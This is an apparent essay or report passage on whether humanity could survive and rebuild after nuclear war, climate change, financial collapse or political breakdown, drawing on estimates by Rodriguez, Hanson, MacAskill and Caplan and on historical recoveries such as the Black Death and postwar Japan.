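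Civilisation might not recover, because survivors may not know how to feed themselves. The Franklin expedition's more than 100 well-equipped explorers died in the Arctic, where the Inuit had lived for centuries, because they did not know how to hunt there. Rodriguez replies that survivors of a modern collapse would have libraries, knives and lighters, and that many would have neighbours who already knew how to farm. This seems right for a village in Kenya or Peru but more doubtful for a city of ten million.

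Radiation would kill many people after a nuclear war, but probably not everyone. A 1983 study found that a 10,000-megaton war would spread lethal fallout over about 30% of the land in the Northern Hemisphere. Rodriguez puts current American and Russian arsenals at about 2,500 megatons, which would proportionally cover about 7.5% of that land. Fallout weakens quickly. As a rule of thumb, its radiation falls tenfold for every sevenfold increase in time since the explosion, so after two weeks it is about a thousandth as strong as after one hour.

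Rodriguez estimates that between 100 and 1,000 people, with enough of both sexes, could repopulate the Earth, so extinction would require almost every group of survivors to die out. If each of *n* groups independently has a chance *q* of dying out, the chance that they all do is *q*^*n*. The following table applies this formula to the 800,000 survivors of her worst case.

| How the survivors live | All die out if each group has a 90% chance of failing | All die out if each group has a 99% chance of failing |
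|---|---|---|
| 800 groups of 1,000 | Practically zero | 0.03% |
| 80 groups of 10,000 | 0.02% | 45% |
| 8 groups of 100,000 | 43% | 92% |

Rodriguez puts the highest plausible failure rate at 90% for a group of 10,000 and 80% for a group of 100,000, which would give a 17% chance of extinction. She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not at some point as the number of survivors falls from 80,000 to 8,000.

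The weak point, as she acknowledges, is the assumption that each group's survival is independent of the others'. If there is a 5% chance of something that would kill every group, such as a nuclear winter much longer than expected, the chance of extinction is at least 5%, however many groups there are. She also spent only one to ten hours on most parts of the question, and calls the result a first step.

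Shulman thought she was too pessimistic about the mildest case. If half of humanity died and nothing else changed, each survivor would have twice as much farmland, machinery and accessible fuel, so he saw no reason for food and power supplies to fail. David Denkenberger, who directs the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, replied that frightened workers might not turn up to run the power stations. The two largely agree about the physical resources but disagree about whether people would keep cooperating. Neither has much evidence, because no modern society has lost half its people.

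Her analysis leaves out two outcomes that matter just as much to the long-term future. Humanity could survive without ever rebuilding an advanced civilisation, or a second disaster could kill everyone in a weakened population. Another commenter suggested that a partial collapse might be riskier than a total one, because some groups could still use weapons of mass destruction.

### Hanson's model of collapse

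The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (2007) that most deaths in a very large disaster would come from the social collapse afterwards. Each specialised system, such as electricity or transport, depends on the others. People also have less reason to be honest when they may not live long enough to benefit from a good reputation. A judge whose life is at stake may take a bribe, which encourages theft, and the threat of theft discourages people from producing goods.

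Hanson then asks how likely a disaster is to kill everyone, using a power law for the sizes of wars. Let *S* be the strength of a disaster, *T* the world's population and *D* the number of deaths. In the simplest version, *D* equals *S* until it reaches *T*, and then nobody is left. In a softer version,

1/*D* = 1/*S* + 1/*T*

so a disaster just strong enough to kill everyone in the simple version kills only half of them. The softer version assumes that people differ greatly in how well they can survive, because of where they live, what they have stored or how healthy they are.

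In the simple version of Hanson's model, the chance of a war that kills everyone is about 1 in 1,000 a year, or nearly 10% over a century. In the softer version, the chance of a war that leaves fewer than 100 people, the number Hanson assumes humanity needs to survive, is about 1 in 500,000 a year, or 0.02% over a century. Both versions use the same record of past wars, so the 500-fold difference comes entirely from an assumption about how much people vary, which Hanson does not estimate from data. Rodriguez's reasoning about scattered groups supports the softer version.

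Hanson expects that once survivors could farm and share ideas as our ancestors did, humanity would regain its present population and productivity within 20,000 years. Recovery may be much faster than that. Early farmers took about 1,000 years to double their numbers, partly because they had to domesticate plants and animals, whereas survivors would inherit wheat, potatoes and cattle. At 1% growth a year, 800,000 people would become 8 billion in under 1,000 years, although rebuilding industry could take longer. Hanson considers the difference between 1,000 and 100,000 years small "on a cosmic scale", but this is true only for someone who cares mainly about the very distant future.

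### Industry without easy coal

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that burning fossil fuels could make recovery harder. The first industrial countries relied on coal that miners could reach with simple tools. Survivors would need a cheap source of heat to make steel, cement and glass, but earlier generations might already have burnt the coal that was easiest to dig. MacAskill thinks enough easily dug coal remains today for a recovery, and one of his reasons for leaving it in the ground is that survivors might need it.

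Hanson thinks depletion would matter little, because growth rates do not seem to depend much on natural resources. But modern growth rates are a poor guide to the effects of global depletion, because a country can import resources it lacks and the world as a whole cannot. Japan, for example, grew rich with little oil of its own by buying it from abroad.

Survivors would have resources that the first industrial countries lacked. Shulman notes that people have already mined huge amounts of metal, which survivors could reuse. They could also make iron with charcoal from planted trees, as Brazil still does for some of its iron. But growing the trees takes a great deal of land, so a shortage of coal would probably slow a second industrial revolution and limit its size without preventing it. None of the four dangers directly uses up coal, but more warming usually means that people have burnt more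 of it.

### Recoveries with and without outside help

*How Worlds Collapse*, a collection of studies of societies that collapsed or overcame disasters, includes a chapter by Haydn Belfield on collapse, recovery and existential risk. The book's premise is that many mechanisms of collapse have stayed the same throughout history. If so, past recoveries should provide some evidence about future ones.

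The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's people from 1347 to 1351. Courts, markets and tax collectors kept working, and England and France soon resumed the Hundred Years' War. English labourers' real wages had roughly doubled by the mid-fifteenth century because workers were scarce. England's population did not return to its pre-plague level until the seventeenth century.

Europe survived the plague without outside aid, which is good evidence that a society can survive an enormous loss of people. But the plague left fields, mills and roads intact, and most survivors were farmers. It most closely matches Rodriguez's mildest case. It is weaker evidence about nuclear war, which would destroy cities and make harvests fail.

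Japan and Germany are better examples of recovery from physical destruction. American bombing burnt large parts of more than 60 Japanese cities, yet trams were running in part of Hiroshima within three days of the atomic bomb. Japan's output per person had passed its pre-war peak by the late 1950s, and West Germany recovered even sooner. Hanson attributes such recoveries to social capital, the habits and institutions that let people work together. Places can rebuild quickly after a war if they have it, but even generous aid may not end poverty where it is missing.

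Both countries had also lost a far smaller share of their population than Europe did in the Black Death (about 4% in Japan and no more than about a tenth in Germany). American aid was too small relative to their economies to explain most of their growth, but they could also buy foreign fuel and machinery and sell to countries that the war had not damaged. After a worldwide collapse, there would be no undamaged countries to help or trade with. Rodriguez points out that people usually cooperate in the disasters that have been studied, but that those people could expect help to arrive.

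### Caplan on permanent dictatorship

Greaves gives a world government that nobody could remove as an example of existential catastrophe, but it would not be a collapse, because cities, power stations and most of the population might survive. *The totalitarian threat* (2008), by the economist Bryan Caplan, gives one of the few estimates of how likely such a regime is.

A totalitarian regime, as Caplan uses the term, tries to remake human behaviour through terror, an official ideology and control of the economy. The main such regimes killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, but none kept up that level of brutality for long. Caplan asks whether the decline in brutality was inevitable or lucky.

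Caplan thinks it was largely luck that the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century did not last. The Nazis fell only because they lost a war. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their regimes were very secure even while millions were starving. Their successors weakened the regimes by easing the terror or trying to reform the system. Caplan thinks they did this mainly because senior officials could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier, and lost faith in their own system. A regime could avoid the comparison by closing its borders, as North Korea has done, but it would then fall behind and might eventually become easy to conquer.

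A totalitarian world state would escape this dilemma because it would have no neighbours to envy or fear. Its economy could stagnate for centuries without endangering its rulers. Caplan also worries about technology that would help with succession, such as brain scans that reveal secret doubters within the ruling party or medicine that keeps a dictator alive indefinitely. He thinks better surveillance of the public would make less difference, since past regimes already controlled them well enough.

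Caplan gives a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next 1,000 years and last at least 1,000 years. He also says how that chance would change in particular circumstances.

| Circumstance | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| What he knew when writing | 5% |
| Cheap genetic screening for personality, with parents free to choose | 3% |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
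| No fall in the number of independent countries | 0.1% |
| Only one country left | 25% |

Caplan's 5% over 1,000 years averages about 0.5% per century. This is five times Ord's estimate of existential risk from either nuclear war or climate change, though a regime that lasted 1,000 years might eventually end, and so might not be an existential catastrophe. The risk this century should be below that average, because Caplan expects world government to emerge only over several centuries.

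In a 2008 post for Econlib, Caplan wrote that nuclear war was the only threat in the book containing his chapter that gave him pause. He was considering the danger to people now alive, for whom a dictatorship several centuries away hardly matters. He also warned that exaggerated fears of other catastrophes could become an excuse for creating a world government.

### Would such a regime last?

One objection is that dictatorships have always fallen. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview of the problem, lists war, resistance and failed succession as the usual causes. Caplan's world state would remove the threat of foreign war, but many threats come from inside. Egorov and Sonin (2026) survey research on these in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, including palace coups, mass protests and the break-up of a ruler's coalition. Dictators often protect themselves by choosing officials for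 loyalty rather than competence. This may keep them in power but make the state worse at other tasks, such as dealing with a failed harvest.

Caplan's estimate also implies an unusually durable regime. If empires end at random after an average of 298 years, as in Ciliberti's data, about 3.5% would last 1,000 years. Caplan's 25% for a world with one country is the chance that its government both becomes totalitarian and then lasts that long, so the chance of lasting must be at least 25%. That would take an average lifespan of more than 700 years. Caplan could reasonably answer that a world state would last longer because, unlike past empires, it would have no neighbours, but no world state has existed to test this.

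North Korea weakens the objection slightly. Its ruling family has held power for almost 80 years, passing it from father to son twice, despite bordering a far richer country.

A collapse could also lead to dictatorship if frightened survivors gave power to whoever promised food and order, but nobody can predict what people will value after a catastrophe. Germany turned to the Nazis after losing the First World War and going through a depression, yet most of it became a stable democracy after losing the Second. We should expect a fresh start to make institutions worse if today's are much better than the historical average, but if they are about average, we have no reason to expect a change in either direction. Evidence that survivors could grow food and make steel does not show that they would build a good society.

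### Dictatorship against deaths

Even if researchers agreed on the probability of a world dictatorship, they would still have to decide whether it would be worse than billions of deaths. The Global Challenges Foundation report treats that as a question of values.

In a rough calculation, whether a war or a long dictatorship would do more harm depends on how much worse the dictatorship makes life and how many years count. A war that killed 5 billion people, each with 40 years left to live, would destroy 200 billion years of life. A dictatorship over 8 billion people for 1,000 years would affect 8,000 billion years of life. If it made each year 10% less valuable, the loss would equal 800 billion years, four times the loss from the war. At 2.5%, the two losses would be equal. If only the first century counted, the war would be worse even at 10%.

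This leaves out the children the war's victims would have had. It also assumes that one can subtract oppression from the value of a life, which many people would reject. Caplan suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction, which means a year under it could have negative value. Others would say almost any life is better than none, and a living population can at least hope to rebel. Better forecasts would not settle this disagreement.

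### What each danger would leave behind

| What remains | Nuclear war | Climate change | Financial crisis | Political breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Ruined in targeted countries, short of fuel and parts elsewhere | Gradual losses, worst on coasts | Intact but partly idle | Damaged where there is fighting |
| Population | Possibly billions dead | Deaths spread over decades | Nearly everyone alive | Ranges from few deaths to tens of millions |
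| Knowledge | Many specialists dead, but books and skills survive elsewhere | Mostly intact | Intact | Intact, unless a regime suppresses it |
| Climate | Close to its earlier state in a decade or two | Hotter for centuries | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Institutions | Gone in targeted countries, under great strain elsewhere | Under growing strain | Banks fail, most governments survive | Broken, or in the hands of a lasting dictatorship |

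*The direct effects of each danger, before it sets off any of the others*

Of the four causes, a financial crisis leaves the most to rebuild with. Fields, factories and skilled workers all remain, and a government can replace a failed currency within months.

Nuclear war does the most immediate damage, but the cold it caused would pass, and unbombed countries would still have their schools and machines. After a collapse caused by climate change, the heat would last and some of the change would still be under way. The world is likely to pass six of 16 climate tipping points at 1.5 to 2 °C of warming, according to *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*. Two of the six are for the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, whose melting would raise sea levels, so survivors might have to move ports they had already rebuilt.

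Political breakdown is the hardest to rank for recovery, because its two extremes, state failure and world dictatorship, would leave such different conditions. After a state fails, people can usually form another, and neighbours may help. A world dictatorship would leave more people alive and more machinery intact than a nuclear war, but its rulers would use both to stay in power. They might also handle other dangers badly. Caplan notes that officials in totalitarian states are afraid to report bad news, and that Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade.

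The order of disasters also matters. If a nuclear war broke out late in the century, after 3 °C of warming, its survivors would endure several years of severe cold and then return to a climate hotter than any people have ever farmed in.
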